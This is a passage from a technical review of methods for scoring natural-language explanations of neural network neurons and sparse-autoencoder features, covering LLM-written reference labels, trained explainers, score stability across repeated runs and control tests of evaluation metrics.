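With p = 0.01, η = 0.13 and three workers, the formula gives a probability of 0.75 when all three say "yes" but 0.06 when two do. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. Oikarinen and colleagues report that this method needs about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic, because a salamander that looks like a lizard to one worker probably looks like one to the others too.

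They reduce the cost further by choosing which images to label. Most images contribute almost nothing to the correlation because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. They therefore sample images more often when the neuron is active and SigLIP predicts that the concept is present, then weight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. Together, the two changes reduce the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

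With this procedure, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* gave the best explanations of vision neurons overall. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and outperformed recent methods based on language models, including DnD. This shows that doing well on top images isn't enough to establish DnD as the best method, though it doesn't reverse the ranking by Bai and colleagues, whose crowd study didn't include linear explanations. Some linear explanations are built from SigLIP's predictions, so the evaluation could favour them if the prior p also comes from SigLIP, which is one of the options Oikarinen and colleagues consider. Comparisons from other groups would also help, since Oikarinen and Weng worked on CLIP-Dissect, DnD and this evaluation.

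The 13% error rate is probably a best case for hidden neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues could measure it only because the dataset already had a label for each concept, and they deliberately chose clear concepts. Workers would probably disagree more about whether an image contains "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", and no existing label could show which of them is right.

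## Comparisons with machine-written reference explanations

Too few SAE features have expert labels to score thousands of explanations, so researchers compare the explanations with references written by a language model. These references are cheap to generate. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could explain 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Neuronpedia's explanations are free to download, along with texts that strongly activated each feature.

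The demand for so many references comes mostly from a new kind of explainer. Explainers are usually language models that are shown texts that activate a feature. The new kind instead receives the feature's direction, which is the vector the feature adds to the network's activity. Researchers insert this vector into the model while prompting it to explain what the vector means. They train these explainers on thousands of directions paired with explanations, usually taken from Neuronpedia. They hold some pairs back and test whether the trained model's explanations match Neuronpedia's on the held-out features.

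Papers on these explainers often call the Neuronpedia label "gold" or "ground truth". In machine learning, these terms can mean just the output that training aims for, and they don't imply that anyone checked the label. GPT-4o-mini wrote the default explanations that *SAEExplainer* took from the site. Meng and colleagues manually inspected 200 random features from an SAE for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. For 155 of them, the top-activating texts showed no coherent pattern. The other 45 had a clear pattern, but the label was accurate for only 23 of them, or 11.5% of the full sample.

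### An explainer that outscored its own references

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several language models to explain SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer receives a feature's direction and layer number, and training raises the probability it assigns to the feature's Neuronpedia label. Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 unseen features with two scores. One was GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how similar each explanation was to the label, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The other was a simulation score, which compares predicted with true activations and doesn't use the label.

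Two other methods tested need no training. The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training feature with the most similar direction and copies its label. SelfIE inserts the direction into a question about the meaning of a word and has an untrained model answer. The table gives the judge and simulation scores multiplied by 100. Standard errors are about 1 point for the judge and 0.7 to 0.8 for simulation.

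| Source of the explanation | LLM judge | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B, pre-aligned with the 8B model | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B, not pre-aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 |
| Nearest neighbour in any layer | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Nearest neighbour in the same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 |

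The judge compares explanations with the Neuronpedia labels, so the labels themselves score 100 by construction, but they score only 43.3 in simulation. The trained 8B explainer loses 24 points with the judge for differing from the labels, yet its explanations predict the features slightly better, scoring 2.3 points higher in simulation. That lead is about two standard errors if we treat the two averages as independent, and the comparison should be more precise than that because both methods were tested on the same features. Li and colleagues formally define the target explanation as the one with the highest simulation score, so the Neuronpedia labels often can't be the target.

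Their error analysis supports this. They examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored 0 and attributed 43.5% of the failures to bad labels, 11% to the judge, 18% to features that fire too rarely to describe well, and only about 27% to the explainer. One feature fired on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer correctly wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts" and scored 0. Because the analysis covered only zero scores, it can't show how often an explainer repeats a bad label and scores 1.

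To check the judge, one annotator looked at 100 comparisons, each with two explanations and their labels, and said which explanation was better or that they were equally good. The judge's ratings implied the same answer 64% of the time. Li and colleagues report 81.25% agreement, but this figure is generous because it includes partial credit for near misses, such as when the annotator saw a tie and the judge's ratings differed by 0.25. The ratings directly contradicted the annotator in only 3 cases, so the judge seems to measure similarity reasonably well. The check did not test whether the labels describe the features.

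The judge is also lenient about scope. It is instructed to rate "mentions of Shakespeare's plays" as a full match for "references to works by Shakespeare", even though only the second fits a feature that also fires on the sonnets. So "the word 'stop'" could get a high rating against the exact explanation of the example feature.

### Why the SelfIE reversal is hard to interpret

The nearest-neighbour baseline beats SelfIE by 18 points with the judge but loses to it by 2.7 points in simulation. This suggests that similarity to a reference can favour the worse explanation, but the comparison depends on how Li and colleagues chose SelfIE's explanations. SelfIE is sensitive to how strongly one inserts the direction. Li and colleagues generated explanations at five strengths and reported the best, which they call an upper bound, but they don't specify which score they used to choose it.

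If each column uses its own winner, or both use the winner by simulation score, SelfIE's simulation score is the highest of five attempts, while the nearest neighbour had only one. That advantage could easily add 2.7 points. The reversal would be convincing only if the judge had picked the winners, because the selection would then not have directly raised SelfIE's simulation score.

Results on other vectors don't show which method is better. Li and colleagues also had the explainers describe the model's complete activity at a token, and the difference in activity between two similar sentences. Neuronpedia has no labels for these vectors, so they could score the explanations only by simulation. SelfIE scored higher than the same-layer nearest neighbour on complete activity (43.3 to 40.7) but lower on the differences (21.0 to 28.6).

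The judge may also prefer the nearest neighbour because of its style. A copied label always reads like a Neuronpedia label, even when it belongs to the wrong feature, whereas SelfIE is prompted for the meaning of a word and tends to produce dictionary definitions. When SelfIE and the labels themselves are excluded, the judge and the simulator rank the remaining five methods in the same order, and all five either copy Neuronpedia labels or learned to write from them. This suggests that similarity to a label is a fair way to compare explainers that write in the same style, but is less reliable when their styles differ. The evidence is weaker because Li and colleagues trained the simulator with Neuronpedia labels too, so it is not independent.

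### Reference Agreement

Meng and colleagues filtered Neuronpedia's labels for quality. Their explainer, SAEVerbalizer, is a Gemma 3 model that learns to describe directions inserted partway through its layers. They score it by Reference Agreement, the percentage of unseen features for which the new explanation matches the reference, as judged by Qwen3-30B.

The judge must answer YES if the two explanations are synonyms, if one is a subset of the other, or if they overlap strongly or have "a strong direct logical/contextual association". Under this rule, the broad, exact and narrow explanations of the "stop" feature would all count as agreeing with one another. Reference Agreement therefore measures whether an explanation is about the right subject, and differences in scope hardly affect it.

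Each SAE has three test sets. The "standard" set has 1,000 features whose labels passed the filter for training data. The two "gold" sets passed a stricter version of that filter. One has 1,000 features from the whole SAE, and the other has 200 with low index numbers. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to prioritize reconstructing the model's activity from the low-numbered features. The table shows the earliest and latest layers that Meng and colleagues tested in each model.

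| Gemma 3 model and layer | Training pairs | Standard | Gold, whole SAE | Gold, low index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 7 | 12,000 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| 1B, layer 22 | 12,000 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 4B, layer 9 | 12,000 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| 4B, layer 29 | 12,000 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 27B, layer 16 | 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 27B, layer 53 | 12,000 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |
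| 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Agreement rises with model size and is generally higher in earlier layers. Each row except the last uses a different SAE, though, so some of the pattern may come from differences in the features. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Two results are evidence against the judge being so lenient that it would approve almost anything. The untrained 27B model agreed with the references only 1.2% to 2.5% of the time. Meng and colleagues also trained a version that received the direction at a twentieth of the usual strength. It learned from the same labels, so it could pick up their style and common topics, but it agreed with the references on only 18.9% of the standard set, compared with 52.3% at the usual strength. Most of the agreement must therefore come from information in the direction. The weakened version still reached 44.5%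 on the low-index features, so part of the 80.5% at the usual strength may be easier to obtain.

Reference Agreement depends heavily on which features are tested. Without further training, the 27B verbalizer also explained features from a smaller SAE on the same layer. Agreement rose to 64.4% on the standard set and 65.9% on the gold set for the whole SAE, but fell to 56.5% on low-index features. The explainer was the same, so the differences come from the features and their references. If one explainer scores 60% on one SAE and another scores 50% on a different SAE, that is not evidence that the first explainer is better.

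### What the filter keeps

The filter uses the same Qwen model as the final scoring. In the first stage, the model receives a label and up to 12 activating texts with the strongest tokens marked. It rates how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the label is, each from 1 to 5, and judges whether the label fits each text. A label passes if both ratings are at least 3 and it fits at least 75% of the texts. The second stage uses eight of the texts and raises the thresholds to 4 and 87.5% for training data. Gold labels need a rating of 5 on both scales.

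The sizes of the training sets give a rough idea of how many labels survive. Each SAE has about 262,000 features. Meng and colleagues reserved 2,200 labels for testing, then trained on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 others, using the largest size for which they had enough labels. Three of the twelve SAEs had enough for 48,000, so labels survived for at least 19% of their features. The share was between 10% and 19% for six SAEs and between 5% and 10% for the remaining three. The SAE from the hand inspection is in the lowest group, which fits reasonably well with the 11.5% that passed that inspection.

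The surviving features have consistent top-activating texts and one describable meaning, and Meng and colleagues noticed that they are more common among low-index features. Filtering removes most polysemantic features and most features with no short description. The 56.1% result therefore applies only to the minority of the SAE's features that are easiest to explain.

Strict filtering also doesn't catch every kind of bad label. The judge sees only activating texts, so it could easily rate "the word 'stop'" 5 on both scales as a label for the example feature. With 12,000 training pairs, only five of the twelve SAEs had higher agreement on the whole-SAE gold set than on the standard set. Either bad references weren't keeping agreement low, or the stricter thresholds didn't remove them.

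### How references pass on their errors

This way of evaluating explanations is partly circular. GPT-4o-mini or a similar model infers a label from top-activating texts, and the filter checks the label against texts of the same kind. The explainer is trained on the labels that pass, then scored on how well it agrees with other labels that passed. If the labelling model tends to leave out conditions such as the negated auxiliary, every later step can reward the same omission.

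Let q be the share of correct references, a the probability that an explainer agrees with a correct one, and w the probability that it reproduces an incorrect one. Its expected agreement is

A = qa + (1 − q)w

A perfect explainer has a = 1 and w = 0, so it scores q under a strict judge. Meng and colleagues found accurate labels for 23 of the 45 features with a clear pattern. Against all 45 labels, a perfect explainer would score 51%, while a copy of the labels would score 100%. A less accurate explainer that shares half of the labeller's mistakes (a = 0.8, w = 0.5) would score 65%.

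The effect of errors in the reference explanations depends on whether an explainer can learn them. An explainer receives only the feature's direction, so it can't predict accidental errors, such as those caused by an unusual set of texts. It can learn the labeller's habits, such as always naming the general topic. Accidental errors lower every explainer's score by a similar amount and mostly preserve their ranking, but systematic errors favour whichever explainer imitates the labeller best.

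Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, provide evidence of both effects. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which in its simplest version computes

f(h) = αh + b

where h is the feature's direction, α is one number and b is a vector. The language model then reads f(h) in place of a word in the prompt. Only α and b are learned, and they are the same for every feature.

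Learning b accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the text of unseen labels. Since b is the same for every feature, it can't contain information about any individual one. Given a zero vector in place of a direction, the model produced generic descriptions typical of the training labels, and when those labels were in capitals, the explanations were too. So most of the apparent progress came from learning what a label looks like. This would add little to the score from an LLM judge that ignores wording, but it would presumably raise BERTScore a lot. But learning the format may also help the model give a usable answer at all.

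Pepper and colleagues also found that a trained explainer can produce better explanations than the labels it was trained on. They had a language model write texts from each explanation and measured how many activated the feature. For Llama 3.3 70B, 69.7% of the texts activated the feature when the explanations came from their best adapter, compared with 50.0% for the original labels (standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points). However, the adapter's explanation was chosen from six candidates per feature, while the baseline's six candidates were copies of one label. Choosing from the label and five paraphrases instead raised the baseline to 60.4%, which left about half of the gap. The adapter also beat the labels in detection on the 70B model, but on SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B the best adapter only tied with them.

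Pepper and colleagues compare the improvement to fitting a line through noisy measurements. The adapter learns a relationship that must hold across thousands of labels, so an accidental error in one label has little effect on it. For one feature, the training label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 50 other features shared, and only 2% of the texts written from it activated the feature. The adapter wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every text written from that label activated the feature. The researchers admit that they picked a favourable example, but comparing the adapter's label with the training label would have penalized this kind of improvement.

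Meng and colleagues defend filtered references as a scalable proxy, without claiming that agreement establishes correctness. For some purposes this is a good defence. Nobody could rate thousands of explanations by hand after every change to a training run. The 27B verbalizer's agreement on the gold set for the whole SAE rose from 1% to 41% after 1,500 training pairs, so the training clearly taught it something about features it hadn't seen. Agreement is much weaker evidence of whether the verbalizer or Neuronpedia describes a feature better. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, a feature's strongest token was always "forever". The verbalizer's label, "forever", improved on Neuronpedia's "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but this improvement can at most count as a match under Reference Agreement.

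### Training on activations instead of labels

*SAEExplainer* uses Neuronpedia labels only to get started, then trains on a score that comes from the network. After learning to imitate the labels, the explainer writes several candidate explanations for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts from each candidate e, and the target network reads them. If a_t is the feature's activation on text t, the candidate's score is

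s(e) = maxₜ a_t

The highest-scoring candidate becomes the winner. The loser is usually the best candidate that falls short of it by a set margin, so that it sounds plausible but activates the feature less. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the explainer assigns to an explanation, π₀ is that probability before this round of training, σ is the logistic function, and β limits how far the explainer moves from where it started. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. A second round repeats the process with candidates from the improved explainer.

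The gains were largest on generative accuracy, the measure closest to the training score, since both depend on whether texts written from the explanation activate the feature. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of DPO raised generative accuracy by 26%. The input score, which measures how well an explanation captures activating inputs, rose by 20.33 points. The output score, which measures how well it reflects the feature's effect on the model's output, rose by 5 points. The second round improved all three further.

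*SAEExplainer* also compares its final explainers with Neuronpedia's explanations from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two layers in each of three models. The trained explainer had the best generative accuracy, the score used in training, on all six layers. It had the best input score on five layers and the best output score on five. The exception for input score was a layer of Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 84.33 and both Claude's and GPT-5's explanations scored 86.33. Its generative accuracy on that layer was 54.50, compared with 49.43 for Claude's explanations.

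The explanations also became less generic. For 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, *SAEExplainer* compares the explanations of features whose directions are far apart. The average sentence-embedding similarity was 0.475 for the default Neuronpedia labels and 0.383 for the trained explainer's explanations. This is a good use of text similarity because it needs no reference, so errors in a reference can't affect the result.

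A score based on activations does not reward imitating the labeller, but it has other weaknesses. Like other tests on generated texts, it does not penalize explanations that are too narrow. Because s(e) takes the maximum, it can also fail to penalize explanations that are too broad. A single text that happens to contain "don't stop" can give "the word 'stop'" the same score as the exact explanation. Generative accuracy would expose that error, because most of the other texts would fail to activate the feature. The score may also favour long explanations that list many triggers, since each trigger gives the text writer another chance to activate the feature. This concern is worth taking seriously because Puri and colleagues found that explainers optimized for simulation had low purity.

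## Repeated runs: similar explanations with different scores

If an explanation scores 0.7 on one run and 0.1 on the next, and only the sampled texts have changed, neither score is good evidence about the explanation. To find out how often this happens, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the usual pipeline in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changing one part at a time: the corpus, the random draw of texts from it, the explainer model, or the wording of the explanation.

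### What changed in each experiment

They used two language models. Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters and a public SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 8. Apertus-8B Instruct is a Swiss multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and they trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on its layer 16. Gemini Flash wrote each explanation from up to ten strongly activating 32-token texts and did all the scoring. The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity.

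They randomly sampled 300 features for Pythia and 2,000 for Apertus, aiming for about 250 that fired on at least one of 10,000 texts. The corpus partly determined which features could get a score. Of the Pythia features, 258 fired on at least one text from the Pile and 215 on at least one from Wikipedia, but only 190 fired on all four corpora.

| Condition | Versions compared | Explanation | Test texts |
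|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code | Written anew for each corpus | Changed |
| Draw | Five random sets of 10 from a feature's top 100 texts | Written anew for each set | Changed |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini | Written anew from the same texts | Apparently the same |
| Paraphrase | The original and three rewordings | Reworded | The same |

### Three measures of stability

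The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's scores across runs. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and an ICC of 0.75 or higher good. The invented example below has three features, a first run, and three possible second runs.

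| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2, steady | Run 2, shuffled | Run 2, all lower by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| **ICC with run 1** | | 0.95 | −0.29 | 0 |

The steady and shuffled runs contain the same three numbers, so their averages are identical and only their ICCs differ. An estimated ICC can be negative, as it is for the shuffled runs, when a feature's scores differ more than the features' averages do. In the last column, the features stay in the same order from run to run, but the ICC is 0 because this version of it counts a shift in every score as instability.

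The second measure, top-k Jaccard lift, depends only on how the features are ranked. It takes the k best features from each of two runs and divides the number in both lists by the number in either. It then divides the result by k/(2N − k), the value expected from picking at random from N features, so a lift of 1 means the runs agree no more than chance. The third measure, a variance decomposition, estimates how much of the variation comes from each pipeline choice and how much from the SAE's architecture.

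### How stable each score was

The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Condition | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

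Rewording an explanation hardly changes its simulation score, but almost none of the score differences between features persist when new texts are drawn from the same corpus. A low ICC across corpora is less worrying in itself than a low ICC across draws from one corpus, because a feature for legal language may really be harder to recognise in computer code.

Part of the instability under new draws, though, came from shifts that affected all features at once. These are the average simulation scores for each draw:

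| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The averages over 239 Pythia features and 159 Apertus features vary by about 0.6 between draws, although independent draws for each feature should make them differ by only a few hundredths. The pattern is nearly the same for the two unrelated models, and the purity averages behave similarly. Something that affected all the features in a draw must have moved the scores. Perhaps the program reused a random seed, so that every feature's texts appeared in the same order of strength, and the scorer tends to give higher numbers at certain places in a list.

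The shared shift explains the negative values but not the poor reliability. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The lift for the top ten features, which such shifts do not affect, was also at chance (0.82 and 0.97).

The way they measured simulation may have added noise. They define the score over tokens, but the prompt they print calls for one number per text. If they ran it that way, each correlation was computed from only a few numbers. With ten texts and no real relationship, the standard error of a correlation would be about 0.33, as large as the spread of scores within a typical draw. The result would then be weaker evidence about the token-by-token version that OpenAI introduced.

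For detection, the ICC exaggerates the contrast between draws and paraphrases. The published figures imply that the noise in a feature's score had a standard deviation of about 0.05 in both experiments, equivalent to misjudging one text in twenty. But the spread between features differed. With the noise removed, its standard deviation on Apertus was about 0.15 in the paraphrase experiment and only 0.013 in the draw experiment, possibly because the draws required features with many activating texts. As a result, the ICC was 0.926 for paraphrases and 0.071 for draws, despite similar noise. For simulation, the noise did increase, from about 0.12 under rewording to 0.35 under new draws.

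Fuzzing had a low ICC even under paraphrase, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that it responds to surface wording and shouldn't be used alone. But average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. A test that barely separates good explanations from bad ones will have a low ICC whether or not wording affects it. Paulo and colleagues reported fuzzing scores above 0.9 for some latents, so the problem may be van der Ben and colleagues' implementation.

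Rankings could be unstable even when the ICC was fairly high. On Pythia, detection had a lift of 42.87 under paraphrase, meaning that nine of the top ten features were the same. Under a change of explainer, detection had an ICC of 0.747 but a lift of only 2.56, or about one feature in common. Ties probably contribute to this, because detection uses ten activating and ten other texts and so moves in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore share the same high score, and the choice of which ones make the top ten is arbitrary.

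### Pipeline choices against architecture

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one kind of SAE is more interpretable than another, so Van der Ben and colleagues compared three kinds: the standard version, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active per token. In the variance decomposition, corpus and draw together account for 85% to 88% of the variation in simulation and purity. Architecture accounts for 0% to 3% in every score except detection on Apertus, where it reaches 15%. These percentages are approximate. For example, the paper's text attributes 59% of the variation in simulation on Pythia to draw, while the full table lists 50%.

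The comparison also somewhat understates the effect of architecture. On Pythia, average simulation scores differed slightly more between the three architectures (0.602 to 0.756) than between the four corpora (0.567 to 0.705), yet the decomposition attributes 38% to corpus and 2% to architecture. Most of the corpus share must come from changes in individual features' scores between corpora. The decomposition can't capture such changes between architectures, because the features of two different SAEs don't correspond to each other.

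When two SAEs are compared by their average scores over many features, with the same texts and settings, changes in individual features' scores largely cancel out. The study casts more doubt on comparisons of averages from different papers, because a gap of 0.15 between architectures is small beside the 0.65 gap between two samples of the same corpus.

### What text similarity could have detected

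Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether researchers could check the stability of scores simply by comparing the texts of the explanations. They measured similarity with BERTScore and with cosine similarity from a small sentence encoder, E5-small-v2. They report that both measures stayed high even where scores varied, and conclude that similarity can't be used to identify unstable scores. The table shows the average similarity between explanations of the same feature, again with Pythia first. The last column rescales BERTScore using the baseline of 0.831 implied by the example on PyPI.

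| Condition | Cosine | BERTScore | BERTScore, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.840, 0.824 | 0.844, 0.832 | 0.08, 0.00 |
| Draw | 0.892, 0.878 | 0.874, 0.864 | 0.25, 0.19 |
| Explainer | 0.853, 0.841 | 0.849, 0.841 | 0.11, 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.942, 0.949 | 0.924, 0.924 | 0.55, 0.55 |

Only the paraphrases are clearly similar by BERTScore. Explanations from different corpora are about as similar as random web sentences, so calling 0.832 high is misleading. The cosines also have a narrow range, usually between about 0.7 and 1.0 according to the encoder's model card, *e5 small v2*.

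New draws produced the second most similar explanations but the least stable simulation and purity scores. One Pythia feature got almost the same explanation in all five draws, similar to "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 and an average BERTScore of 0.944, yet their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The detection score was 0.650 in every draw.

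Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to the test texts, and the reason a text measure misses it is simple. Let s(e, T) be the score of explanation e on test texts T. Between two draws, the score changes by

s(e₂, T₂) − s(e₁, T₁) = [s(e₂, T₂) − s(e₁, T₂)] + [s(e₁, T₂) − s(e₁, T₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new explanation and the second is the effect of the new texts. BERTScore compares only e₁ and e₂, so it can't detect the second effect, and neither could a perfect measure of their similarity in meaning. If the two explanations are identical, the first bracket is zero (apart from randomness in the scorer) and any change in score must come from the texts.

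The finding therefore rules out BERTScore as a check on whether a score is stable, but it is not evidence that BERTScore is a bad measure of an explanation's quality. In the paraphrase experiment, where the test texts stayed the same, explanations were most similar and simulation, detection and purity were most stable, as one would hope. A fair test of BERTScore would keep the test texts fixed and check, feature by feature, whether larger differences in wording go with larger differences in score. Scoring every draw's explanation on every other draw's texts would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the texts.

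Different explanations also received similar scores. One Apertus feature was explained as "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile, "Attribution of statements, observations, or beliefs" on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub, yet its simulation scores stayed between 0.677 and 0.823. A researcher who saw only these scores would have thought the result stable, but the low BERTScore of 0.828 correctly reflected how little the explanations had in common. Each explanation was scored on texts from the corpus it came from, so all of them could score well without describing the feature in general.

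### The proposed stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers check stability before they interpret any difference in scores:

1. Choose one factor, by default the random draw, and repeat the whole evaluation several times while changing only that.
2. Compute the ICC. Below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
3. Compute the top-k Jaccard lift between runs. Below 2, treat the choice of top features as close to chance.

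They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected activating texts, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one stability measure. The check is practical at this scale, since five draws on Pythia took 5,970 language model calls and about six hours.

The threshold for lift is too lenient. With 250 features and k = 10, a lift of 2 means that two runs share fewer than one of their ten best features on average. As the detection results show, an unusually uniform set of features can fail the ICC threshold even when there is no more noise than usual. Reporting the typical change in a feature's score next to the ICC would reveal such cases.

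Averaging repeated draws could also make the scores more reliable. If a single draw has reliability ρ, the average of m draws has reliability mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Detection had a reliability of 0.178 on Pythia, so it would take about 14 draws to reach 0.75. Simulation, with an estimated reliability of 0.12, would take 22.

### Limits and evidence from other studies

The study measures reliability, not validity. For example, detection with random negatives would give "the word 'stop'" the same perfect score on every draw. The experiments also cover only one layer per model, with 100 to 267 features per condition and a single scorer. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made their scores look more stable than they were. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia changed little for simulation (0.797) and detection (0.868) but fell from 0.650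 to 0.459 for purity.

The choice of scorer may matter less than the choice of texts. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, rescored its explanations with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE. However, both scorers come from the same company, and a correlation doesn't show whether one gives higher scores overall.

Rankings were more stable in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), where the explanations and the scorer stayed fixed and only the test texts changed. Across 49 features of GPT-2 small, simulation scores on the two sets of texts had a rank correlation of 0.732, although 44 of the features scored higher on the same set. New test texts can therefore leave the order of features largely unchanged. Chen used a different model, SAE and scorer, so the comparison doesn't show why the rankings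 were more stable.

Average scores over groups of features also seem to carry some information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and finds that features that reappear in several SAEs get noticeably higher detection scores than those that don't, a difference that pure noise in the scores would not produce.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that the usual scores mix the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature, and proposes tests that need no written explanation. But metrics that don't use explanations can also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, partly by rerunning them on the same SAE with new random seeds. Two metrics that don't use written explanations,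 Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, did so badly across the audit that Chanin advises against using them.

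## Control tests: whether a score depends on the explanation

A stable score can still depend on something other than the explanation. Researchers check for this with control tests. They change or remove something that should affect the score, such as the explanation, the predictions that follow from it, or the network, and see whether the score falls.

### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics this way. They represent an explanation as a list of yes-or-no labels, one per input, which record whether the explanation applies. A metric compares this list with the neuron's activations. They start with a correct list and damage it in one of two ways:

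- **Missing labels.** Each "yes" becomes a "no" with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels.** Random "no" labels become "yes" until there are about twice as many "yes" labels, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

A good metric should give the damaged list a lower score for every neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if this happened for over 90% of neurons in both checks, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

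To see why some metrics fail, suppose a neuron is either on or off and fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs. The correct list scores 1 on every metric in the table. The second and third columns show what the damaged lists would score in this example, and the last two show how often the score fell for the real neurons. IoU is the number of inputs where the explanation applies and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of the two happens.

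| Metric | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
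| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the failures come from class imbalance. Half of balanced accuracy is the share of non-activating inputs that the explanation rules out. In the example, 100 wrong labels among 99,900 such inputs lower that share by only 0.001, and so lower balanced accuracy by about 0.0005. If the neuron fired on a tenth of all inputs, doubling the labels would lower balanced accuracy by 0.056. Precision falls by half in both cases because it compares the wrong labels with the right ones, not with all the non-activating inputs.

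SAE latents fire rarely, so they have far fewer active examples than inactive ones, and detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy or a similar metric. The AUC underlying CoSy's score and FADE's clarity has the opposite weakness, because it hardly penalizes an explanation that is too narrow.

A good metric can still fail a check if the test inputs are poorly chosen. Pearson correlation passed both checks when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it over all inputs. When they used 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, as simulation tests often do, it failed the extra-label check because the score fell for only 60.3% of neurons. In the example above, only about one non-activating input in a thousand has a wrong label, so 25 random inputs would include one about 2.5% of the time. Close negatives solve this problem by deliberately including the wrongly labelled inputs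 in the test.

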